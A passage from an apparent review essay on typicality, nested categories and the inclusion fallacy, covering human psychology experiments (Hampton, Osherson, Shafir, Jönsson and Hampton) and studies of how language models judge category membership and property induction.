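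One possible explanation is that some words have two senses. A car headlight is a lamp in one sense, but not in the household sense, in which lamps count as furniture. If so, students who avoided the inconsistency should have used the household sense and denied that a headlight is a lamp. Hampton checked this for the 44 objects on which between a quarter and three quarters of the students gave the inconsistent pattern. Among the other answers, 230 placed the object in neither category and 232 placed it in both. Double meanings could therefore explain about half of the cases at most, and they don't explain the car seat well, since eight students called it both a chair and furniture.

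Hampton's explanation is that people understand "chairs are furniture" as a generic, like "birds fly". In the second experiment, students rated the general statements again after judging the exceptions, and they were just as confident as before. Hampton expected that most would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture. People may judge such statements by similarity. Chairs resemble other furniture because they have legs and are found in homes. Car seats resemble chairs because they have a back and people sit on them, but those features may not be enough to make a car seat resemble furniture.

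This makes it risky to assume that one everyday category contains another. A model that values every kind of furniture highly but values car seats little is inconsistent only if it counts car seats as furniture. A tester needs to check all three links, including the one from car seats to furniture.

Biological categories are safer, but they can still cause this problem. Hampton cites a study of folk classification in which people considered a scrub oak an oak, and an oak a kind of tree, but did not consider a scrub oak a tree. Robins and penguins probably don't raise the problem, since almost everyone knows that both are birds.

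### Word probabilities and embeddings

The first tests of typicality in modern language models used word probabilities. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) measured the probability each model assigned to the category name for Rosch's 565 items, such as "bird" after "A robin is a" or "A penguin is a". The models included BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. The rank correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. A second test measured how far the models extended a made-up property from an item to its whole category, and the correlations ranged from 0.27 to 0.45.

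Some of this agreement may have come from common phrases. Misra and colleagues also tested a much simpler program that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts from Wikipedia. In the first test, it did almost as well as several of the smaller language models.

Other researchers have looked at embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent words. Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than forty models on 1,049 items from 34 categories used in three classic psychology studies. They measured how similar each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared the results with people's typicality ratings.

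Most of the correlations were below 0.2. BERT reached 0.38, and two even older methods that produce only embeddings also did better than most of the recent models of the kind used in chatbots. But the embeddings were fairly good at separating one category from another. When Shani and colleagues grouped the items by the similarity of their embeddings, the groups' agreement with the human categories was about 0.55 in the models' best layers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

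Shani and colleagues concluded that language models learn the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure. This reasonably describes the similarities they measured, but it is doubtful as a claim about everything the models know, because models do much better when asked about typicality directly. The researchers also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, whose embeddings aren't public.

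### Asking about typicality directly

In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, in five languages, to rate how typical items were of eight categories, such as animals, sports and vegetables. They told the model to act as a 35-year-old living in the relevant country, explained what typicality means and asked for a rating from 1 to 10. They averaged ten ratings of each item and compared the resulting rankings with how often people in that country had listed the same items.

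| Language | Average rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| French | 0.74 |
| English | 0.69 |
| German | 0.46 |
| Spanish | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.17 |

The low Portuguese correlation may be due more to the human data than to the model, because the Portuguese lists came from children and the others from adults. The German data came from only twenty people. The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain the ranking well, since French had the highest correlation but accounts for only an estimated 3% of the text, compared with 28% for English.

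Models agree less with people at a different level of the hierarchy. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers and eight open models to list types of 187 everyday things, such as dogs, fir trees and drinking glasses. They compared the five types that came most readily to people with the five that came most readily to each model, and even the best model matched only 24% of people's types. For dogs, both its list and people's included the Labrador, the German shepherd and the golden retriever, but the model had the beagle and the husky where people had the dachshund and the chihuahua.

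The models also invented types. On average, about a third of their answers didn't appear anywhere in a large collection of Italian text. For example, Llama 3.1 70B produced a "white Scotch fir", apparently by copying the pattern of real names. But the 24% is probably a little too low, because Pedrotti and colleagues counted only exact matches, so a singular didn't match its plural.

They also gave the models an easier test. For each category, they took the types people listed most and least readily, such as a glass tumbler and a shot glass, and checked which made the sentence "… is a type of glass" more probable. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the more readily listed type 73% of the time in categories where people had produced up to five types, and 61% of the time where they had produced more than ten, compared with 50% for guessing. When the same model had to list the types itself, it matched only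 21% of people's top five. The two scores aren't directly comparable, but they show that a model can have some information about typicality that doesn't appear in its own lists.

### Why embeddings and answers can disagree

Most of Shani and colleagues' results are below 0.2, far lower than the 0.69 that Gupta and colleagues found in English. Pedrotti and colleagues also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT's direct ratings reached 0.60 to 0.64. Part of the gap probably comes from using different models, categories and human data. Shani and colleagues used human ratings, while Gupta and colleagues used lists. There are also reasons to expect the two methods to disagree for the same model.

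Shani and colleagues' main typicality results come from a model's input embeddings, which represent words before the model processes them further. When a model answers a question, it can use everything it has learned about robins and penguins, including that only robins fly. This difference can't fully explain the weak correlations, because they were even weaker in the later layers that best separated the categories. Another possible reason is that the similarity between two embeddings is a single number that combines everything they represent. "Robin" and "penguin" could be equally close to "bird" overall and still differ in the few respects that matter for typicality.

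Direct questions about typicality could also make a model look more human than it is. Gupta and colleagues' prompt gave a robin and a penguin as examples of typical and atypical birds. Psychology textbooks also commonly cover typicality, and Gupta and colleagues note that GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on published norms. The model could therefore have reproduced what psychologists have written about typicality without relying on typicality in its other answers.

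The second possibility matters most for nested categories. A model that correctly rates robins as more typical birds than penguins may or may not answer a question about birds as if it were about robins. These correlations do not show which it does, because the researchers never asked the models for a judgment or preference about the group as a whole.

### Naming one member

Another approach is to ask for a single example. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts, eight times each. One was "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." All but one of the prompts named a category, and the other asked the model to pick a word. Some of the categories were nested, such as animal, mammal and dog breed.

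The models gave similar answers. Oak made up 95% of the trees they named, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers varied more in other categories, and the most common reptile made up only 27% of answers. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

The one-word limit doesn't seem to have caused this, since oak was still the first tree in 95% of replies without the limit. Responses also varied little when Parikh asked 44 of the models for an unusual fruit. Durian made up 44% of the answers and rambutan 34%.

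The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named oak first. The human data came from American undergraduates in about 2004, who listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh counted only the first. The procedures therefore differed, but a broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

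Countries were one of the two exceptions. The students lived in the United States, and 66% of them named it first, while the models named it in only 2 of 820 answers.

Word frequency explains the models' favourites poorly. Parikh identified the most common word in ordinary text among all the answers that any model gave to each prompt. That word was the models' favourite in only 14 of the 96 cases. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up just 4 of the 828 vegetables. The favourites made up 63% of the answers on average, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency. Frequency had some influence on the rest of the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.30 between how common a word was and how often the models gave it.

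Typicality explains this example better. When Rosch and Mervis ranked twenty vegetables by people's ratings, carrots came second and potatoes sixteenth. But typicality doesn't fully explain the answers either. Oranges ranked first among the fruits, just ahead of apples, but the models almost always said "apple" and named an orange only 3 times in 828 answers. When Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, models and people had the same favourite in only 5 of 14 categories.

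A model could answer "apple" in all eight runs even if it would rate apples as only slightly more typical than oranges. The Census therefore shows which member of a category a model names by default, while ratings better show how typical the other members are. The default also depends on the question's exact wording. Diamond made up 30% of the answers for "a gemstone" and 88% for "a precious stone", although the second figure came from a smaller set of models.

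Parikh also checked when these favourites appear in training, using open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The biggest change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests paired with good responses. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the 105 models' favourites rose from 23% to 54% at this stage. After two later stages, which reward better responses, the share was 58% and then 57%.

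Some of that rise came from the model learning to answer questions, since a model that hasn't been fine-tuned often continues the text in some other way. To exclude this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities the models gave to about six popular answers for each prompt. Before any fine-tuning, the models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% expected by chance. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning left that share at 68% but raised the favourite's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%. The model had apparently picked up most of its favourites from ordinary text, and fine-tuning made it give them more consistently.

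By contrast, OLMo 3.1 32B never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers before fine-tuning, but afterwards it was the most common choice, at 14%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of them, it was the output of a made-up random-word generator, which returned it more often than any other word. Those examples are a plausible source of the model's preference, but Parikh hasn't tested whether removing them would prevent it.

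## The inclusion fallacy in human reasoning

People rate robins as more typical birds than ostriches, but the ratings don't show whether people think mainly of robins when they answer a question about all birds. Experiments on property induction, in which people infer that one category has a property because another does, come closer to showing this. When told that robins have some unfamiliar property, many people find it more convincing that all birds have it than that ostriches do. This is the inclusion fallacy, and it looks like a mistake because every ostrich is a bird.

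These experiments are about judgments. Nobody asked the participants which birds they preferred or how much a bird was worth.

### Arguments about unfamiliar properties

In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) studied short arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions, so all bears love onions". They counted an argument as strong to the extent that believing the premise leads people to believe the conclusion. In the basic task, people see two arguments and choose the stronger one.

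Psychologists usually use a "blank" property in these arguments, such as having sesamoid bones or an ulnar artery. Most people don't know which birds have an ulnar artery, so they have to rely on what they believe about robins, ostriches and birds in general.

Osherson and colleagues described thirteen patterns in people's choices. The table shows three of the patterns that involve nested categories. Its examples come from *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023), a later study in which people and GPT models did the task.

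| Pattern | Argument people find stronger | Argument people find weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Premise typicality | Robins have it, so birds do | Penguins have it, so birds do |
| Conclusion specificity | Blue jays and falcons have it, so birds do | Blue jays and falcons have it, so animals do |
| Inclusion fallacy | Robins have it, so birds do | Robins have it, so ostriches do |

Premise typicality is reasonable because robins resemble more of the other birds than penguins do, so a fact about robins is better evidence about the rest. Conclusion specificity is correct because a property can't be more likely to hold for all animals than for all birds.

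The inclusion fallacy breaks the rule that people follow in the case of birds and animals. If the strength of an argument is the probability of its conclusion given its premise, the ostrich argument can't be the weaker one:

P(all birds have it | robins do) = P(ostriches and all other birds have it | robins do) ≤ P(ostriches have it | robins do)

Since the same people can get one comparison right and the other wrong, they probably weren't applying the rule in either case.

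### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson and colleagues proposed a model in which people judge these arguments by similarity. It gives each argument a score:

strength = a × similarity(premise, conclusion) + (1 − a) × coverage

Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the weight *a* is between 0 and 1. Coverage is the premise's average similarity to the members of the smallest category that includes everything the argument mentions. For an argument from robins to ostriches, that category is birds. If there are several premises, coverage is the average of each member's similarity to the premise it most resembles, so blue jays and falcons together cover birds better than either does alone.

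Suppose the only birds are robins, sparrows and ostriches, and that a robin's similarity is 1 to itself, 0.9 to a sparrow and 0.3 to an ostrich. The coverage of birds by robins is then

(1 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.73

A robin's similarity to birds as a group is also its average similarity to the members, which is again 0.73. With equal weights, the two arguments score

robins to birds: 0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.73

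robins to ostriches: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.52

The coverage term is the same in both, so the difference comes from similarity. The ostrich argument scores lower with any positive weight on similarity, because an ostrich is less like a robin than the average bird is. The model doesn't predict the fallacy for every bird, though. An argument from robins to sparrows scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.82, which is above the score for all birds, as logic requires.

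The model also produces the other two patterns in the table. If sparrows and ostriches have a similarity of 0.3, ostriches cover birds with an average of only (1 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.53, so they are a worse premise than robins. Extending the category from birds to animals by adding three mammals, each with a similarity of 0.1 to robins, lowers the average for robins to 2.5 / 6 = 0.42, so "all animals" is a weaker conclusion than "all birds". The model never uses the fact that birds are animals, and it gets this comparison right only because the mammals are unlike robins.

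The model is wrong to average across species when the claim is about all birds. A single species without an ulnar artery makes "all birds have an ulnar artery" false, so the claim can't be more probable than it is that the least likely species has one. An average would suit a question about one bird picked at random, which can easily be more likely than an ostrich to have the artery.

The model assumes that people think of "birds" even when an argument mentions only robins and ostriches, but Feeney (2007) concluded that psychologists had overestimated how often adults do this. The fallacy doesn't depend on this assumption. Someone who never thinks of birds would judge the ostrich argument by similarity alone, which gives 0.3 instead of 0.52 and widens the gap.

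*Truthlikeness and the inclusion fallacy* (Cevolani, Coraci and De Benedetto, 2025) summarizes the psychologist Steven Sloman's model, which represents each category as a list of features, without using the wider category. Learning that robins have an ulnar artery links the artery to the features of robins, such as flying and being small. A conclusion then seems convincing to the extent that its category has those features. "Birds" shares many of them and "penguins" shares few, so this model also predicts the fallacy. We can't tell from the fallacy alone which model is right, because both explain it by the similarity between the premise and the conclusion.

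### Lawyers, athletes and sofas

When a property is unfamiliar, we can't be sure what people are agreeing to. Someone who accepts "birds have an ulnar artery" may mean only that birds generally do. Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990) tried to remove this doubt in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies* by using familiar properties and the words "every single".

The experimenters first taught participants the difference between a probability and a proportion. In one example, participants estimated the probability that every single car on the Massachusetts Turnpike at rush hour is American-made, and then the proportion of those cars that are. In the first of two experiments, 40 University of Michigan students gave an average probability of 0.16 and an average proportion of 0.60, so they seem to have understood that "every single" allows no exceptions.

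The students then imagined interviewing a varied group of people in a shopping mall, including young lawyers, inexperienced lawyers and labor-union lawyers. They rated the probability of twenty statements, such as "Every single lawyer in the group is conservative" and "Every single young lawyer in the group is conservative". The group was small enough for such statements to have some chance of being true. Each of five categories was paired with three narrower ones, making fifteen pairs. In each pair, the broader statement couldn't be more probable than the narrower one.

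On average, the Michigan students gave the broader statement the higher probability in 10.1 of the 15 pairs, and every student did so at least once. Forgetting the details of the group doesn't seem to explain this, because students who remembered them better made about as many of these errors.

In the second experiment, 47 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the error in 5.6 of the fifteen pairs on average. They gave equal probabilities in about 3.8 pairs and rated the narrower statement more probable in the other 5.6. Random answers would also make the two directions equally common, so the size and pattern of the errors are better evidence. The students gave an average probability of 0.50 that every athlete in the group was strong, but 0.295 that every unsuccessful athlete was. They also rated how typical each adjective was of each group. The more typical it was of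 the broad group than of the narrow one, the larger the error tended to be, with a correlation of 0.87 across the fifteen pairs, which random answers wouldn't produce.

Shafir and colleagues found the same effect with fruit. People thought it more probable that every apple in a supermarket was red than that every sour apple there was red, even though the supermarket had both sour apples and others.

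They also suggested that people may judge how likely a conservative person is to be a lawyer, instead of how likely a lawyer is to be conservative. This swap would produce the error, because a conservative person is more likely to be a lawyer than a young lawyer. But it also seems to predict that people would think "every apple is red" more probable than "every ripe apple is red", since a red thing is always at least as likely to be an apple as a ripe apple. That result would be surprising. The experiment couldn't test such cases, because in all fifteen pairs the trait was less typical of the narrower group than of the broader one.

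Jönsson and Hampton (2006), in *The inverse conjunction fallacy*, used statements that people already believe. For example, people agreed that all sofas have backrests but were less willing to agree that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do. They named the effect after the better-known conjunction fallacy, in which adding a detail makes a claim about one person seem more probable, whereas here it makes a claim about a whole group seem less probable.

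In their first experiment, 21 students in London judged 28 such sentences as true or false, and each student saw only one version of any sentence. They accepted 72% of the general sentences and 51% of the specific ones. This difference is between groups of students, so it doesn't show that any one person held both beliefs.

Another 21 students therefore saw both versions, usually about eighteen sentences apart. Students contradicted themselves in 20% of the pairs by accepting the general sentence and rejecting the specific one. They did the reverse, which is consistent, in 8%. Even when students accepted both sentences, they were more confident about the general one in 97 of 154 pairs and about the specific one in 25.

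Jönsson and Hampton explain this in a similar way to the robin result. They propose that people judge "all sofas have backrests" by how important a backrest is to their idea of a sofa. When people think of an uncomfortable handmade sofa, they combine that idea with their idea of uncomfortable handmade things, most of which have no backrest. The backrest then seems less important, so "all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests" seems less true. In this account, people never look for a sofa without a backrest, though only such a sofa could make either sentence false.

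### When people notice that one group contains another

People might make these errors because they don't know that one group is part of the other, because they know it but don't think of it, or because they think of it but don't see why it matters. The evidence favours the second explanation, at least for most of the errors.

Jönsson and Hampton checked whether people know that the narrower group belongs to the wider one by asking another 21 students whether sentences such as "All uncomfortable handmade sofas are sofas" were true. The students accepted 90% of the sentences. Only 12 of the 21 agreed that futuristic fruit wagons are wagons, but removing the six most doubtful sentences made almost no difference to the results of the first two experiments. The sofa result therefore differs from Hampton's earlier finding about car seats, where people denied that the narrower group belonged to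 the wider one.

Sloman found that people neglect inclusion even when an argument goes from a category to one it contains and is therefore certain. According to Jönsson and Hampton, people tended to judge "All birds have ulnars, so all robins do" stronger than "All animals have ulnars, so all robins do". They also judged an argument from all animals to all mammals stronger than one from all animals to all reptiles. Both arguments in each pair are equally strong because both are certain, but people preferred the one whose two categories were more alike.

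The effects disappeared when Sloman added the inclusion relation to the arguments, for instance by saying that robins are animals. So people do use the relation when someone points it out. But some participants may have taken "animal" to mean "mammal", as people often do. They would then have been right to doubt the conclusions about robins and reptiles, and telling them that robins are animals would also have corrected this misunderstanding. The ambiguity can't explain all of Sloman's results, because he also used plants and mosses. It doesn't affect the original fallacy either, since almost everyone counts an ostrich as a bird.

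People still commit the fallacy when they see the two sentences side by side. Jönsson and Hampton gave 18 students all 28 pairs of sentences and asked which sentence in each pair was more likely to be true. The students chose the general sentence 46% of the time, the specific one 4% and "equally likely" 50%. Asking for a comparison may have encouraged them to find a difference. In the last experiment, 19 students saw the same pairs together but judged each sentence separately as true or false. The direct contradictions fell to 12%, compared with 4% for the reverse pattern. Without the six doubtful items they fell to 9%, but with so few students, this is not clearly different from the rate for the reverse pattern. Even so, only one student avoided the contradiction completely.

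Anyone testing whether a person or a model understands inclusion should therefore decide whether to state the relation, for example that ostriches are birds. Stating it tests whether the answerer can apply the rule, while omitting it tests whether the answerer thinks of the relation unprompted, which is where most human errors occur.

### Whether the answers are mistaken

If people were answering the literal questions, their answers break a rule of probability, but that doesn't mean they were being unreasonable. Jönsson and Hampton mention the philosopher Gilbert Harman's example of a starving person who discovers an inconsistency in their beliefs and should sensibly find food rather than fix the inconsistency. Other defences go further, treating the answers as correct responses to a slightly different question.

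The simplest of these is that people hear "birds have an ulnar artery" as a generic statement, like "birds fly". Someone could then reasonably be more confident about birds than about ostriches. This may well explain some answers to the original question, especially when the question leaves out the word "all".

The idea that people read these sentences as allowing exceptions is a poor explanation of the later experiments. Shafir and colleagues told their students that "every single" allows no exceptions, and the students still made the error. Jönsson and Hampton tested four wordings on 69 students: "all", "all" with "always", "every single" and "100%". Overall, students accepted 72% of the general sentences and 60% of the specific ones. The wording made no reliable difference to that gap, though the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. A defender could reply that people treat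 even "every single" loosely when they aren't thinking about exceptions. That may be true, but it comes close to conceding the point, because the mistake the critics describe is ignoring possible exceptions to a claim about every sofa.

A related defence is that the extra words change which things people have in mind. People usually take "All coins are made of metal" to be about the coins in use now, and may think of ancient coins made of another material only when a question mentions old Egyptian ones. Likewise, "young jungle ravens" may remind people that animals in jungles need camouflage and that some birds change colour as they grow up. If "ravens" covers only familiar ravens in one sentence and all possible ravens in the other, the two judgments don't contradict each other.

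Jönsson and Hampton reply that people should then remember the exceptions they have just thought of, so students who had already rejected the specific sentence should have been more reluctant to accept the general one. But the contradiction was about as common in that order (23%) as in the other (17%). The defence is also weak when the sentences are next to each other, because people can then see the one about jungle ravens while they judge the one about all ravens. It doesn't explain the ostrich example either, because most people can't work out anything about ostriches' arteries from what else they know about ostriches.

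### Informative guesses

Cevolani and colleagues defend the original answers in a different way. They accept that "all birds have this property" is less probable than "all penguins have this property" (they use penguins instead of ostriches), but argue that it can still be the better guess. If you want to learn as much as possible about birds, a bold claim that is mostly right may be more useful than a cautious one about a single species. They measure this with truthlikeness, a philosophical term for how close a claim comes to the whole truth about a subject.

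Their example has three kinds of birds (robins, sparrows and penguins) and four features: flying, wings, a beak and the unfamiliar property. A claim gains 1 point for each kind of bird it describes correctly. If only the unfamiliar property is wrong for one kind, the claim loses a quarter of a point, because one of the four features is wrong. It gains nothing for a kind it doesn't mention. The total is then divided by the number of kinds.

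Someone who knows that robins have the property must choose between claiming that all birds have it and claiming only that penguins do. Both claims include penguins, so the points for penguins cancel out. The choice depends on whether it is worth adding sparrows. If *p* is the probability that sparrows have the property and *k* is the number of features, the expected gain before division is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1/k

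which is positive when

p > 1/(k + 1)

With four features, the threshold is 0.2. Sparrows share three of the four features with robins, so Cevolani and colleagues suggest a probability of about 0.75. The expected gain is then 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.69 points, so "all birds" is clearly the better guess.

This is a good reason to make broad guesses in some situations. A biologist choosing which hypothesis to investigate might prefer the one about all birds, even though it is less likely to be true. It is less clear that people in the experiments were trying to make informative guesses. An instruction to choose the "stronger" argument could be read that way, but Shafir and colleagues explicitly asked for probabilities, and informativeness is irrelevant to those. Cevolani and colleagues suggest that truthlikeness might also explain the sofa results but leave this to future work. That explanation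 is difficult to apply because those students said that one sentence was true and that a sentence it implies was false, rather than choosing the more useful of two guesses.

The scoring rule may also favor broad claims too often. Penguins share two of the four features with robins, so the same method suggests a probability of about 0.5. That is above the threshold of 0.2, so "all birds have it" would also be a better guess than "all sparrows have it". Yet people usually find arguments with narrower conclusions stronger, as they do with birds and animals, and the similarity-coverage model explains why they would do so for sparrows but not for ostriches. The threshold is even lower with more features, and at nineteen it would be worth adding a species with only a 6% chance of having the property.

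### Bayesian accounts

Bayesian accounts treat induction as updating probabilities on new evidence. The psychologist Evan Heit proposed one for arguments of this kind, and *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) compares it with the main findings of the previous 25 years. On this account, people have beliefs about which groups of animals tend to share properties. Learning that robins have an ulnar artery rules out the possibilities in which they don't, and the strength of the argument is the new probability of its conclusion.

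As Cevolani and colleagues point out, this account explains why arguments about similar and typical animals are stronger, but it can't explain the inclusion fallacy. Whatever people believed beforehand, "all birds have the property" can't be more probable than "all ostriches have the property". A Bayesian can therefore either treat the fallacy as an error that needs a separate explanation or conclude that people are reporting something other than the updated probability.

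People might take a "stronger argument" to mean one whose evidence raises the probability of its conclusion more. Suppose someone gives robins a 25% chance of having an ulnar artery, ostriches also 25%, and all birds 10%, and then learns that robins have one. All birds can have it only if robins do, so the probability for all birds rises to 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%. The probability for ostriches might rise to 50%. The conclusion about ostriches is still more probable, but the evidence has raised its probability by only 25 percentage points, compared with 30 for all birds. Someone who interprets strength this way could choose the argument about all birds without making a mistake.

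Philosophers call this kind of boost confirmation and have used it to defend people who commit the ordinary conjunction fallacy. Jönsson and Assarsson (2016) argue that confirmation can't explain the inverse version, and they reject four ways a defender might try to extend it. With the sofa sentences, for example, students get no new evidence about sofas, so they have no boost to report, and those who reject the specific sentence after accepting the general one have still contradicted themselves.

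## How language models carry properties up and down a hierarchy

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might have picked up the inclusion fallacy. A model that commits the fallacy would find it more convincing that all birds share a property with robins than that ostriches do. Only one large experiment seems to have tested this directly, on two models that are now old, and it found little sign of the fallacy. Most later experiments have tested other inferences, such as whether a property of birds extends to robins and penguins. All of this research is about judgments, not preferences.

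### GPT-4 and the inclusion fallacy

Han and colleagues asked people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose the stronger argument in each of a series of pairs. The pairs covered eleven of the thirteen patterns that Osherson and colleagues had described, in three domains: mammals, birds and vehicles. Each pattern had 24 pairs per domain, for a total of 792. For most patterns, including the inclusion fallacy, the researchers picked the pairs for which the similarity-coverage model predicted the largest difference, so the fallacy had a good chance to appear.

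The human data came from 110 people online. Each judged 66 pairs on a six-point scale, so each pair received about nine ratings. The researchers gave GPT-4 every pair once, describing the model as an expert on the subject and telling it to write down its reasoning before answering. They tried four prompts and reported results for the one that best reproduced the expected patterns.

They then counted how often the predicted argument won and applied a sign test, which gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if both arguments were equally likely to win. The results for the inclusion fallacy were:

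| Domain | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | No clear preference (p = 0.06) | No clear preference (p = 0.06) | No clear preference (p = 0.84) |
| Birds | No clear preference (p = 1.0) | Against the fallacy (p < 0.001) | No clear preference (p = 0.84) |
| Vehicles | Fallacy (p < 0.001) | No clear preference (p = 0.54) | No clear preference (p = 0.54) |

GPT-4 didn't reliably commit the fallacy in any domain, including vehicles, the only domain where people did. For birds, it usually preferred the argument about a single species, as logic requires. With 24 pairs, a p-value below 0.001 means at least 21 choices went the same way.

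This counts against the claim that models inherit the human error, but people made the error so unreliably here that models had little to inherit. The GPT-3.5 results add almost no evidence because that model also failed to prefer typical premises to atypical ones, and its answers often depended on which argument came first.

The GPT-4 results are more useful because GPT-4 preferred typical premises in all three domains but didn't reliably commit the fallacy. A tester who finds a typicality effect in a model therefore can't assume that the model also breaks the inclusion rule.

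GPT-4 may also have avoided the fallacy for a reason unrelated to category membership. In a second experiment, Han and colleagues had 610 people and the same models rate 1,168 single arguments from 0 to 100. For arguments from one mammal to all mammals, GPT-4's ratings were unrelated to people's. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback had made it less likely to endorse conclusions that go beyond established facts. A chat version of GPT-3.5 was explicitly cautious in almost a quarter of its answers about whole categories, mentioning that it was neutral or that the matter was difficult to determine. A model that gives low ratings to every conclusion about "all birds" will tend to prefer the ostrich argument, even if it never uses the fact that ostriches are birds.

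Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the inclusion test on newer models. The experiment used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, and models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the result is a poor guide to current models. Repeating the test would be fairly easy, because Han and colleagues released all their arguments and human ratings.

### From a category to its members

Early experiments had to train models further before testing them on unfamiliar properties. In *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) trained three small models, including BERT, to label sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. They then taught the models an invented fact, such as "a robin can dax". The models extended it more readily to other birds, such as sparrows, than to animals such as zebras. The dissertation *On Semantic Cognition,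 Inductive Generalization, and Language Models* tested 31 models and found that they could predict the properties of new concepts in simple settings but struggled to do so robustly.

Researchers can question an instruction-following model without this extra training. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four models questions of the form "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". "Daxable" is an invented word, so a model can't have learned beforehand which animals are daxable. The models were small by current standards, with between 2 and 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

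The questions used 2,016 pairs in which the second category belonged to the first, such as toys and dolls, and as many pairs in which it didn't, such as fruit and puppies. Half of the unrelated pairs were as similar as possible, to check whether the models relied on similarity. One of the two measures of similarity came from people picking the odd one out of three things. It represented each broad category by the average of its members, which is close to a prototype. By this measure, an eagle's similarity to "bird" is 0.95, a bee's is 0.92 and a penguin's is 0.82. A model that used similarity alone would extend a property of birds to bees before penguins.

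The models' accuracy ranged from 79% to 90%, depending on the model and the similarity measure, compared with 50% for guessing. When the property changed between the premise and the conclusion, as in "birds are daxable, so robins have feps", the models correctly preferred "No" in 83% to 98% of cases, so they weren't just preferring "Yes" whenever the two categories were related.

But similarity also affected the answers. The probability of "Yes" had a rank correlation of 0.59 to 0.68 with the odd-one-out measure, and of 0.26 to 0.42 with a text-based measure. These correlations partly reflect membership itself, since members usually resemble their category more than outsiders do. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore compared similar and dissimilar pairs separately for members and outsiders. Members mostly got a "Yes" even when dissimilar, and outsiders seldom did even when similar. In both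 groups, though, similar pairs got a higher probability of "Yes" than dissimilar ones.

Sloman found a similar effect in people but didn't ask about animals outside the category, such as bats or bees, so we can't tell from that work whether membership limits people's inferences in the same way.

### Looking for the taxonomy inside the model

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for the part of a model's internal state that represents whether one thing is a kind of another. As a model reads a question, each of its layers turns every word into a new list of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a method called distributed alignment search, which works roughly like this:

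1. Ask the model whether a property of birds extends to orchids, which should give "No".
2. Ask it whether the property extends to robins, which should give "Yes".
3. Run the orchid question again, but replace part of its activations with the corresponding part from the robin question.
4. Check whether the answer changes to "Yes".

If copying produces the expected answer, the copied part probably carries the information that the second category is a kind of the first. The method used 3,000 examples to learn which combinations of numbers to copy. In the best results, copying produced the expected answer in between 80% and 90% of new cases. Copying usually worked best from the end of the second category's name, such as "robins".

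A method that learns from examples could succeed by creating a pattern that the model doesn't normally use. To check for this, the researchers also trained the method to make the model favour the arbitrary words "chart" and "view" instead of "Yes" and "No". The method always scored lower with the arbitrary words, which suggests that the original result reflected a pattern the model normally uses.

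They then tried the method on cases where membership and similarity conflict, such as penguins and bees. The best scores fell from 80–85% to 63–67% with the odd-one-out measure, but only from 86–90% to 81–85% with the text-based measure. In another version, the training examples included only similar members and dissimilar outsiders, so the method could have learned to copy information about either membership or similarity. Its scores dropped substantially when the researchers tested it on dissimilar members and similar outsiders, so it had relied more on similarity.

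Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in these models. This may be too strong, because the experiment shows only that one method failed to isolate a part that carried membership alone. Some of the drop may also come from the models' mistakes, since they were already less reliable about dissimilar members and similar outsiders before anyone changed their activations. Still, entanglement wouldn't be surprising, because most members of a category resemble one another, and a model can therefore predict most text well without separating the two.

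### "All bears", "bears" and "some bears"

It is hard to say whether the effect of similarity is an error, because "birds are daxable" is a generic statement. A model that extends the property to robins but not to penguins contradicts itself only if it takes the sentence to mean "all birds are daxable".

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, tested whether models treat statements about "all bears", "bears" and "some bears" differently. They adapted an experiment in which adults and children as young as four heard one of these statements about a new property, then judged whether a particular bear had that property. People said it did most often after "all bears", less often after "bears" and least often after "some bears".

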